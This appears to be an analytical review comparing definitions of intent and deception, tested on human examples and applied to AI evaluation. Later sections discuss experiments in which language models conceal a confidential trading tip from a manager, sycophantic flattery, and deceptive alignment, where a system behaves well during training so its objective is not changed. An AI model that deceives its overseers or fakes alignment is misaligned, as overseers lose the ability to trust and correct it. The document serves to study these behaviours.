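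Ward and colleagues use the more ordinary case of a woman who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 7, so she gains 5 by donating. Keeping the money would be worth 4 if she were guaranteed one of the benefits anyway, and 8 if she were guaranteed two, so it takes two benefits to make keeping the money at least as good as donating. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she does not intend this because it is not part of any such pair.

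The third refinement concerns luck. An agent may bring about an outcome in some circumstances and merely benefit from it in others. Suppose a student values a pass at 10 and a distinction at 12, and studying costs her 1. She thinks four kinds of exam are equally likely:

| Exam | Result if she studies | Result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Fail | Fail |
| Ordinary | Pass | Fail |
| Easy | Distinction | Fail |
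| The paper leaks and everyone gets a distinction | Distinction | Distinction |

Studying is worth 7.5 on average and not studying is worth 3. Guaranteeing her the pass in the ordinary exam would raise the value of not studying to 5.5, and guaranteeing her the distinction in the easy one would raise it to 6. Guaranteeing both would raise it to 8.5, which is more than studying is worth. Under Ward and colleagues' full definition, she therefore intends to pass if the exam is ordinary and to get a distinction if it is easy. If the paper leaks, she gets a distinction without having intentionally caused it.

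The 2018 definition misidentifies what this student intends. It says that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value possible, and prefers no other possible value. The student would therefore intend a distinction and not a pass, even when the paper leaks. Ward and colleagues make the same objection with an algorithm that earns reward for the time people spend watching videos. It earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. The 2018 definition implies that this is the only viewing it intends. They prove that under their own definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

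Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw part of the difficulty. They remark that people usually say someone with a lottery ticket "hopes" to win, and that it may make sense to count every reasonably good result when outcomes are uncertain. But "hopes" does not fit every unlikely outcome. If a sniper fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but kills his target, he intended to kill. Ward and colleagues' definition also counts the killing as intended, because the shot was worth firing only for the cases in which it would hit.

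### Instead of what, and described how?

Both definitions compare an action with a *reference set* of alternatives, which an observer must choose. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. Ordinary questions about reasons are ambiguous in the same way, because "why did you take that job?" can mean "why work?" or "why that one?" Dependence on the reference set is therefore not a defect, as long as whoever reports an intention also reports the alternatives.

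The choice of variables causes more trouble. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has one variable for the collision and another for the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, the person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Without a rule like this, people could escape almost any charge by describing what they did in fine enough detail, as Bob could by saying that he intended the fire but not the destruction of his garage.

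Another objection is that the test requires people to value impossible situations. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, asks what a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance would gain if the insurer paid but there had been no explosion. The question makes sense in his case, since insurers make mistakes, but it makes less sense for a woman who runs a marathon. A lift to the finish line would not make staying in bed as good as running, because she wants to have run the race. To find what she intends, we would have to suppose that she both stayed in bed and ran 42 kilometres.

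### Mistakes, and plans that outlive their reasons

Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Philosophers have discussed this case since the 1960s because Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, yet did not intentionally kill him.

Both definitions get this right, for different reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that someone intends an action only if they had an alternative and expected no alternative to be better. Louis would have preferred not to hit a stranger, so he did not intend to run the pedestrian over. Ward and colleagues apply their definition to the world as the agent believes it to be. Louis believes that the accident kills a stranger and leaves his uncle alive, so he could not have intended his uncle's death as an effect of the accident.

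The predictive measure wrongly excluded the prisoner who tries an electronically locked door every morning, and using the agent's own beliefs helps here too. She tries the door because she thinks the guards might have forgotten to lock it, so by this definition she intends to get out. Similarly, under English law since the Criminal Attempts Act of 1981, people can be guilty of attempting something impossible if they thought it was possible.

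The definitions do worse with people who act against their own judgement. Suppose a man drives across town to buy a lamp and hears on the way that it has sold out. He has no other errand and thinks it would be better to turn back, but he drives on and parks outside the shop. He plainly meant to get there. Yet turning back was already the better option without any outcome being guaranteed. If that was his only alternative, the smallest set of outcomes that makes it as good is the empty set, so the definitions imply that he intended no outcome. Under the 2018 definition, he also did not intend to drive on. The same argument applies whenever people choose an option they believe is worse, as a dieter does when she orders dessert despite thinking she would be better off without it.

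The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, from the 1980s, fits the driver better. In this account, intending something means being committed to a plan. Once people have settled on a plan, they normally stop weighing it against the alternatives and work out how to carry it out, so they can easily stay committed after the reason for the plan is gone.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, lists commitment as a requirement for a definition of intent, because without it we couldn't distinguish an intention to do something later from a plan that someone is only considering. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets this requirement because it applies to the choice of a whole policy, which settles the agent's future actions. This covers only part of what Bratman means by commitment. A policy can include driving on after hearing the news, but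 under the definition, there is an intention only if the agent gains something by following the policy. We could suppose that the driver values finishing what he starts, but adding values to fit what he does would again make any behaviour look optimal.

It is more reasonable to limit the definition's scope. Ward and colleagues say that they are defining the intention *with which* someone acts, and that intentions for the future are a separate matter. The definition correctly implies that the driver set out with the intention of buying a lamp, but it does not cover the intention that was still moving him when he parked.

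### Reading intent from behaviour

Observers rarely know an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy, much as Kenton and colleagues do in their test for agency. If Bob puts his matches away when he learns that the insurer will pay regardless, he intended the payout. If he still starts the fire after learning that Alice's car is about to be scrapped, he did not intend to destroy it.

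Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses the best policy however the observer changes the situation. The proof needs this assumption in both directions:

- *If the agent changes its policy, it intended the outcome.* Guaranteeing something that Bob was going to bring about anyway does not alter what burning the garage is worth to him. If he is optimal and stops, leaving it alone must have become at least as good.
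- *If the agent intended the outcome, it changes its policy.* Once the alternative is better, an optimal agent takes it. The two may also be equally good, so the proof further assumes that the agent keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better.

People's behavior can mislead an observer in both directions. Bob might put his matches away because the insurer's generosity makes him suspect a trap, and an observer would wrongly take this as evidence of his intention. Or someone may carry on from habit after getting what they wanted, as cinema-goers did with stale popcorn. An observer could ask people why they did or didn't change course, but they may misreport their reasons. A graded measure might suit imperfect agents better than a yes or no. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes one, an "intention quotient", for judging after the fact whether an autonomous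 system meant to cause harm.

The behavioural test still works well on simple systems. Ward and colleagues apply it to an agent trained on a video game in which the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept going to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

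With language models, guaranteeing an outcome can change other things too. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text with the intention of teaching the user to make explosives, and refused because the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. The extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. An evaluator could try to separate these explanations by naming C-4 in both versions of the request, so that only the user's knowledge differs.

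### What people call intentional

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people about a company chairman who is told that a new plan will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can, and he approves the plan. In another version, the plan will help the environment, and he is just as indifferent. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports that 82% of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but 77% of those who read about the benefit said he had not helped it intentionally.

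The effect has held up well. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues asked a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a larger difference, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 92.5% saying that the help was not. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two successes, including *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* found no such effect among 416 Iranian students, with 26 reading each of 16 different scenarios. Even 26 readers should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the German one, so the population or the scenarios may matter.

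Some philosophers suspect that people call the harm intentional only because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. If so, people should stop calling it intentional once they can blame him another way. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, had 67 people rank four statements about him. One said that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Another said that he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally, and still deserved blame. Of the participants, 52% ranked the first statement highest and 21% the second. So most people probably mean it when they call the harm intentional, though researchers still disagree about why they do.

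The chairman would have approved the plan even if the environment had been going to suffer anyway, so under the causal definitions the harm is a side effect, and so is the help. This matches most people's judgment about the help but contradicts their judgment about the harm. The definitions cover only *intending* an outcome, which is different from bringing it about *intentionally*, and this difference could explain some of the conflict. However, *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on blame, reports that people are also more likely to say that the chairman "intended" the outcome when it is harmful.

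However the causal definitions are adjusted, they cannot match both answers if they use only the chairman's beliefs, preferences and options, since these seem to be the same in both stories. A definition that matched ordinary usage would have to depend on whether the outcome was bad. That would make it less useful to an evaluator who wants to know what a system is trying to achieve, because the answer would partly depend on the evaluator's own values. It is reasonable to accept the mismatch, but then "the system did not intend the harm" will sound more reassuring to the public than it should.

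### Foreseen side effects in law

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem by recognising more than one kind of intent. Under the American Model Penal Code, which many states have adapted, someone causes a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. English lawyers similarly distinguish *direct* from *oblique* intent. In murder cases, English judges direct juries that they may infer intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this.

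Bob therefore causes the payout purposely and destroys Alice's car knowingly. In the standard English example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, without wanting the passengers to die. Ashton's paper on oblique intent applies the 2018 definition to this man, assuming he values the insurance at 100, going shopping instead at 1, and the deaths at some negative amount. Under that definition, he does not intend the deaths. Ashton therefore adds a definition under which an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds some high threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim.

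The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths are not virtually certain. But they are certain to die if the man gets what he wants, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The condition also reduces the problem caused by using separate variables for closely linked events, because someone who intends a collision but not the death that is sure to follow obliquely intends the death.

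Oblique intent also covers effects that most people would not call intended. Ashton accepts that someone who has a tooth pulled obliquely intends the pain, but few patients would say they intended it. The definition also treats the chairman's two plans alike. If he was practically certain of the effects, he obliquely intended both the harm and the help, whereas most people say he intended only the harm.

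Ashton's definition of direct intent, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, has a more serious problem. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The last condition can also be met by *implicit aim*, which requires only that some other action would have been less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as reflecting how courts infer what people want from what they do. But Bob would then directly intend the loss of Alice's car too, because leaving the garage alone would have been less likely to destroy it. The distinction between direct and oblique intent would disappear. A woman who drives to work knowing she could have an accident would directly intend the accident, since staying at home is safer. Requiring an explicit aim avoids this problem, but applying that condition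 requires knowing what the agent wants.

Legal practice is also an imperfect standard for the human check because courts use intent for more than describing minds. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and that courts routinely infer it, impute it or treat a fiction as fact. In a Singapore case that Ashton describes, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate. Under the law, the outcome depended on whether one side had known that the other was mistaken. Because the programs were deterministic, the court asked what the programmer had known when he set the price, months before the trades. That approach gives little guidance for a system that has learned its own strategy.

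### Scoring an impulsive act

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) instead propose a Functional Intentionality Test for AI systems, based on criteria from American case law and philosophy. An evaluator scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then averages the five scores. A system with an average below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at averages of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. They describe levels 0 and 1 as reactive, and levels 3 and 4 as persistent, self-directed pursuit of goals.

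Suppose a man in a bar hears an insult and at once throws his glass at the person who said it. A fairly generous evaluator might score him like this:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2 | He has a goal, but only for a moment |
| Foresight | 2 | He expects the glass to hit the other man, and thinks no further |
| Volition | 2 | Nobody told him to throw it |
| Temporal commitment | 0 | He does not persist with anything |
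| Coherence | 2 | Throwing a glass is a sensible way to hit someone |

His average is 1.6, which puts him at level 1. Even with a 1 for temporal commitment, he would reach only 1.8. Yet his conscious object was to hit the man, so under the Model Penal Code he acted purposely, the most serious of its four categories. Chiappetta and Mahari's example, an imaginary AI system that drafts and revises contracts, scores about 3.

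The test measures how persistently and coherently a system pursues goals, so that developers can decide how much oversight it needs. A low score for a sudden outburst makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a clear false exclusion if the test were meant to show whether someone intended an act. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from a system's low level that it did not intend some particular harm. Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a proposal and "not a validated benchmark". Nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would give the same system similar scores, and the thresholds between levels are provisional.

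## Deception defined with and without intent

The usual definition of deception requires the deceiver to have beliefs and an intention to mislead. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs, so several groups have proposed definitions that replace intent or belief with something less controversial.

### Four kinds of definition

Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* takes the traditional definition of deception from a survey by the philosopher James Mahon. A person deceives someone by intentionally giving them a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. Philosophers usually define a lie as saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it, so a lie that convinces nobody is not deception.

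The causal-game definition comes from a 2023 paper by Ward, Toni and colleagues, who represent games as causal models. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

S intends an outcome, in the sense discussed above, if guaranteeing that outcome would have made another action as good as the one S chose. An agent believes φ if it acts as though φ were true and would act differently if φ were false.

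*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the intent clause with a game. One player, who is either strong or weak, defends or retreats, and then her opponent decides whether to attack. Because she is rarely weak, her best policy is always to defend. If her opponent were never going to attack, she would be content to retreat when weak, so by defending she intends to prevent an attack. Under this definition, the deceiver must intend to influence the other player's decision, not their belief.

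Functional definitions instead look at what a signal does for its sender. Park and colleagues, whose definition Shkolnikov (2026) discusses in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, give a narrower version with three conditions on a signal:

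- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
- The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver now believes.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's own belief.

They present this as a definition that avoids attributing intentions to a model. But the last condition still attributes a belief to the sender.

Thormann keeps the structure of the traditional definition but weakens its parts. A *g-belief* and a *g-desire* are states that together tend to bring about the desired thing if the belief is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat has both in a very limited form, since its reading and its setting together determine whether the heating comes on. A table has neither, because it cannot remove a leg when someone wants it to fall over. The states must also exist because they play this role,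 whether through design, training or evolution. This requirement allows a g-belief to be false.

An agent *strategically deceives* another if its behaviour gives the other a false g-belief, or prevents a true one, while the agent itself g-believes the opposite. The agent must also behave this way because it g-desires that the other have the false g-belief and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it. A thermostat can't deceive anyone, because it has no states about what others believe.

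A small difference in wording affects whether a racing tipster counts as deceiving a customer when he has no idea which horse will win but says that one is certain to. If the horse loses, the traditional definition excludes him because he did not believe that the tip was false, while the causal-game definition includes him because he did not believe that it was true.

The causal-game definition, as restated, also counts some acts as deception that are not. Suppose a man wants an umbrella because he has read a forecast of rain. The shopkeeper has seen a newer forecast and knows it will stay dry, but sells him one anyway. Her act meets the definition because she intentionally causes his purchase and he has a false belief that she does not share. She has taken advantage of his mistake, but she did nothing to create it. The definition would exclude her if it also required her action to cause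 or maintain his false belief.

Chen and colleagues' last condition does not require the receiver's belief to be false, which also leads to an odd result. If a woman thinks a museum is open but tells a friend it is closed, and it happens to be closed, she has deceived him under their definition, provided she gains from it. Most people would probably say she tried to deceive him and failed.

### Six human episodes

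| Episode | Traditional | Causal game | Functional, Park's version | Functional, Chen's version | Generalized beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sells a car that she crashed and says it has never been in an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A poker player raises with a weak hand and her opponent folds | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A seller says truthfully that she has driven a car for six years without an accident, knowing that its previous owner crashed it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
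| A salesman has come to believe his own false pitch | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A mother convinces herself that her son does not smoke cannabis | Paradox | No | Possibly | No | No |
| A woman honestly gives the wrong date, and gains from it | No | No | No | No | No |

Park and colleagues require deception to be systematic, and Chen and colleagues add, to distinguish it from careless falsehood, that the pattern must recur across contexts. Read strictly, these functional definitions exclude even a plain lie if the woman who tells it never tells another. One could still count her lie as deception because she would lie again in the same situation, but an observer would need to know more than what she did to establish that.

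The bluff may work without the opponent ever believing that the player has a strong hand. If there is €100 in the pot and she bets another €100, he has to pay €100 for a chance to win €200. He should fold unless he thinks the chance of a bluff is above one in three. If he puts it at 30%, he folds while still thinking that she may well have nothing. Under the causal-game definition, he counts as believing that her hand is strong, because he does exactly what he would do if he knew it was. The traditional definition leaves open whether 70% confidence is a belief.

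Some players bluff because a memorised chart tells them to raise with certain bad hands. A player who follows the chart without thinking about her opponent has no desire for him to believe anything, so under Thormann's definition she does not deceive him. Everyone at the table accepts bluffing, which makes the bluff fair but does not change any of these verdicts.

All the definitions include the seller who misleads with a true statement, since none of them requires a false one. This matters for detecting deception in AI systems. Starace and colleagues built an artificial character for a text-based game to mislead players about what would serve the players' goals. In 95.8% of its deceptions, the character used misdirection, such as selective framing, rather than fabrication, so a system that only checked facts would have missed nearly all of them.

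The honest mistake is based on an example from Thormann. Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. When John mocks her for saying so, she shows him the phone, and he wrongly concludes that it is Tuesday. She benefits because he stops mocking her, but she has not deceived him. None of the five definitions in the table counts this as deception, but Thormann points out that some purely behavioural definitions do. Christian Tarsney, for example, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and time to think. Mary's statement meets this definition, although Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements by AI systems, not deception in general.

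The salesman is the hardest case. Suppose he tells customers that his water filters remove lead. He knew this was false when he started, but after two years of repeating it he believes it and uses a filter at home. Under definitions that depend on his beliefs, he stopped deceiving customers when he convinced himself, although they hear the same words and lose the same money. Under Park and colleagues' definition, he is still deceiving them. Under Chen and colleagues' three conditions, he is not, because his customers' belief matches his own. But Chen and colleagues also suggest treating an error as deception if it is more likely when it benefits whoever makes it, keeps recurring and reliably influences the receiver, and his false claim meets all of these criteria.

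Ordinary usage seems to favour excluding him, since we would say that he misleads his customers but has fooled himself. Excluding him creates a problem for AI safety. Thormann remarks that a chatbot trained to satisfy its users might acquire the false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant, because that belief is useful. Its flattery would then not be strategic deception, and a test that compared its statements with its beliefs would show no discrepancy.

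Thormann also concedes that the definition is inadequate for people and other agents with real beliefs and intentions. A bored guest may smile without deciding to, because some part of him wants the host to think he is enjoying himself. The smile could meet Thormann's conditions for deception even though the guest intended nothing. Thormann replies that the definition is meant for systems that may lack real intentions, and that real intentions matter more where they exist. Misclassifying the smile therefore limits the definition's scope but does not refute it.

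### Deceiving without intending to

In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), the philosopher Vladimir Krstić argues that human deception does not require intent either. He starts with female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. They deceive the males without knowing it. For Krstić, behaviour is deceptive if its *function* is to mislead and it does mislead, where its function is whatever natural selection or a similar process recently selected it for.

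Krstić's human example is the women of Renaissance Venice who put belladonna, a plant extract, in their eyes to enlarge their pupils and look more beautiful. Modern research suggests that people's pupils widen most when they look at someone who attracts them sexually. According to Krstić, large pupils looked beautiful because they falsely suggested that the woman was sexually receptive. The women did not know about this effect, so they could not have intended to give that impression, but the belladonna still made them look more beautiful by misleading people. Krstić compares them to the fireflies, which are after food and get it by misleading their prey.

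This account still excludes honest mistakes. The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing it, and described this as unintentional deception. Krstić disagrees, because Mele was trying to inform his son. But the account may include the filter salesman. If his pitch has survived because it wins sales by misleading people, misleading them is arguably still its function, whatever he now believes.

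One objection is that the argument is circular, since Krstić uses the belladonna case to support the theory and the theory to show that the case is deception. Krstić can reply that the case also qualifies under a rival theory of animal deception, which requires a false signal that regularly benefits its sender and misleads its receiver. But this will not convince someone who thinks that animals "deceive" only in a loose sense. The word "deception" may cover two properties, as "optimizer" seems to.

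A more practical objection is that a behaviour's function is hard to determine. Perhaps men simply liked large eyes, in which case the belladonna misled nobody. Or it misled them, but the fashion spread because rich women had started it. Krstić separates defining deception from identifying cases of it, and leaves much of the second task to other work. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a system deceives needs to do both.

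### Self-deception

Krstić mentions a mother who deceives herself about whether her son smokes cannabis. She may then start deceiving herself about why she no longer cleans his room, where she might find some. Applying the traditional definition to her makes her both deceiver and victim, which leads to two paradoxes. She must believe that her son smokes, as the deceiver, and also that he doesn't, as the victim. She must also carry out a plan to mislead herself without noticing it, because the plan would fail if she knew about it.

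The causal-game definition leads to a plainer contradiction, because it requires the same person to act as though a statement is true and not to act as though it is. One might reply that people do behave inconsistently, like the mother who says that her son doesn't smoke but avoids his room. Dennett held that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly what a person believes. Thormann avoids the problem by defining strategic deception as something one agent does to another.

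Some philosophers save the traditional definition by dividing the mind into parts, one of which deceives another. Krstić objects that on this view the person does not deceive herself, and that it is hard to say what such parts would be. Others divide a person over time. A man who wants to miss a dull meeting can write the wrong time in his diary and trust himself to forget. The definition fits him without paradox, but his case is very different from the mother's, because she is misleading herself in the present.

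Mele gives up the intent. In his example, Sid wants Roz to love him, so when she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. His desire distorts how he reads the evidence, but he has no plan to mislead himself. Krstić thinks that this turns self-deception into a mere mistake, and proposes three conditions instead:

- A desire, emotion, interest or unconscious strategy leads the person to do something.
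- The function of doing it in that situation is to mislead.
- Because of this, the person ends up misled.

Krstić also counts Sid as deceiving himself, on the grounds that the function of his rationalising is to mislead. The two accounts differ over whether the function of Sid's reasoning was to produce his error. Krstić calls it fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations have this function, but Mele's account does not rely on that claim.

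The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that the function of self-deception might be to help people deceive others, and he later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. Liars may give themselves away through nervousness or the effort of keeping a story straight, and believing the story would help them avoid both.

An experiment published in 2019 by the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele supports this view. After people had taken a test, the researchers told some of them that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. These people became more overconfident in private than the rest. The researchers also raised some people's confidence by giving them imprecise feedback, and this made them more persuasive. The experiment shows that people inflate their beliefs when it could help them persuade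 others, but not that they still knew the truth at some level.

The view also does not easily explain self-deception that only harms the self-deceiver. Krstić gives the example of parents who convince themselves that they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia. It is hard to see whom this belief could help them deceive, or what they would gain from it. Trivers and von Hippel could reply that a tendency to self-deception may be useful overall without being useful every time.

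If they are right about cases like the salesman's, definitions that require a deceiver to know the truth have the awkward consequence that he stops counting as a deceiver just when he becomes more convincing.

### A human definition without the other person

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, investigated whether language models deceive when nothing in the prompt encourages it. They started with a psychological definition of human deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal, fabricate or otherwise manipulate information, in order to create or maintain in others a belief that the communicator considers false. They adapted it for language models by "omitting human-related behaviors". The new version drops the references to emotional information and non-verbal means, which seems harmless, but it also drops the words "in another or in others".

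Without those words, the definition no longer specifies whose belief the model is trying to create. Wu and colleagues then describe deceptive behaviour as maintaining a belief that the model itself considers false, which sounds more like the paradox of self-deception than like deceiving a user.

Their test gives a model a list of facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In half of the chains, one link is missing. From the answers, Wu and colleagues calculate two scores:

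- *Deceptive intention* is the logarithm of the model's success rate on complete chains divided by its success rate on broken ones. A model that is right about 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones scores ln(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. A positive score means that it tends to invent links, and a negative score that it tends to overlook them.
- *Deceptive behaviour* is the probability that the model gets a broken chain wrong but then correctly answers a question about a shorter stretch containing the same gap. Wu and colleagues treat the second answer as what the model really believes.

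Wu and colleagues also asked each question in reverse, to cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no". They tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier on chains of 3 to 80 people. Both scores generally rose with chain length, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. The researchers acknowledge that a systematic error could produce a high intention score and guessing a high behaviour score, but regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception.

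A person can get high scores for both intention and behaviour without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose a woman is working out whether she can get from her village to a distant city on 20 connecting buses. She is trying to get the answer right, but she loses track halfway, assumes there must be a way, and says yes. When a friend asks about three of the stops, she sees at once that one connection doesn't exist. If she often does this, she will do better on complete routes than on broken ones, which gives her a high intention score. She will also keep correcting herself on shorter stretches, which gives her a high behaviour score. Reversing the wording of the question won't remove the bias, because she tends to assume that a route exists, whether the question makes that answer "yes" or "no".

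This is a clear false inclusion, caused by removing the other person. The original definition would exclude her because she never tried to make anyone believe something she thought was false. Shkolnikov similarly criticises the study itself, arguing that the answer to an easier question shows what a model favours after reading that question, not what it believed earlier. Shkolnikov adds that nothing in the test shows that misleading the user would benefit the model. Wu and colleagues do show that models make lopsided mistakes on long chains and can correct them on short ones, which is useful to know but isn't deception.

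### Classifying risks and explaining mechanisms

Shkolnikov argues that a broad behavioural definition of deception, such as Park and colleagues', can be useful for classifying risks, since a false belief may do the same harm however it came about, but that it is too coarse to explain why a system misled someone. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses two coins to generate a statement about its plans. One coin determines whether the plan includes trading on inside information, and the other whether it includes admitting this. A quarter of the time, the stated plan is to make the trade and hide it. Nothing in the machine selected that answer for its effect on anyone, even though it looks like deceit.

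Shkolnikov therefore defines *deceit* as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective, which may come from outside the system. To show that a model meets this definition, researchers would need to rule out other explanations of a false answer.

One such explanation is that the model had not made a choice it could conceal. When a person secretly chooses a number, we assume she has it in mind before she reveals it. Shkolnikov asked two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, but the models' later answers were spread across all ten options. No choice had existed in any run, so a model that changed its answer was not lying. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the text instead,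 the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%.

Other experiments found better evidence of something like deceit. The models played a trader who had received a confidential tip, and a manager called Amy asked whether they had. When Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she did. A woman selling a crashed car likewise has little reason to hide the accident from a buyer who has seen the repair bill. With negatively worded questions, however, the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

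Shkolnikov also asked where the deceptive strategy came from. Telling the models to hide the source of the trade increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with only giving them a reason to hide it. Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows that a deceptive objective belonged to the model itself, because the objective could have come from the prompt or the training data.

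This is a fair conclusion about where the objective came from, but a poor requirement for deception. A spy who lies on orders still deceives people, and everybody learns to lie partly from others. Shkolnikov rightly allows for such cases in defining deceit, and treats the origin of the objective as a question about agency.

Thormann argues that mechanism matters for risk as well as for explanation, because a system that keeps track of what its listeners believe can adapt its deception to each of them, while one that deceives by reflex cannot. An opossum that plays dead whenever it is frightened will do so even in front of a predator that isn't fooled, whereas a con man who isn't believed will try something else. A behavioural definition may therefore be enough to decide that a system needs attention, but not to estimate how well its deception will work on new people.

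### Good behaviour until probation ends

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that defined mesa-optimizers also described *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training so that training will not change its objective, and plans to pursue that objective later. The paper gives three conditions for this. The system must care about what happens after training stops adjusting it, understand that training is selecting it for a different objective, and expect the threat of being changed to end.

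A warehouse worker might think safety checks are a waste of time, but carry out every one for six months and stop the day after his probation ends. This worker cares about how he will work later, knows what his manager is looking for, and knows when the assessment will finish. Although he tells no lies and does his job well during the assessment, he also deceives his manager in the traditional sense, because he intends her to believe that he will keep doing the checks.

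The comparison is imperfect because probation threatens his job, not his opinions. The original idea is closer to a dissident in a re-education camp who pretends to be converted so that the sessions will stop. Either person may fail to meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer if their planning does not compare options against an explicit objective. This seems irrelevant to whether they are deceiving anyone, which is a reason not to make internal search part of the definition of deception.

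Another worker might have the same record for a different reason. She joins full of enthusiasm, carries out every check, and gets bored after six months. She never planned to stop, so she deceived nobody. The manager could tell the two workers apart by extending probation to a year without changing the work. The first worker will probably keep doing the checks for another six months, while the second will still get bored at the same point as before. This works only if the manager extends probation before it ends and the first worker does not realise that the extension is a test.

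## What the wrong verdicts have in common, and how a definition can be repaired

The definitions in the last seven sections go wrong about different people, but a short list of assumptions accounts for most of the errors:

| Definition | Human episode that troubles it | Error | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search for an explicit objective | A man works out how to clear his debts | False exclusion, if "explicit" means easy to extract | A goal stored in readable form |
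| Improbably good outcomes | Alice presses the button that destroys paintings | Wrong goal | Full information |
| Improbably good outcomes | A Go player has a master waiting to take over | False exclusion | A clear boundary around the system |
| Reliable movement to a target | A couple start a house and finish a workshop | Wrong goal | A goal that stays fixed |
| Reliable movement to a target | Someone's hair turns grey | False inclusion | A clear boundary around the system |
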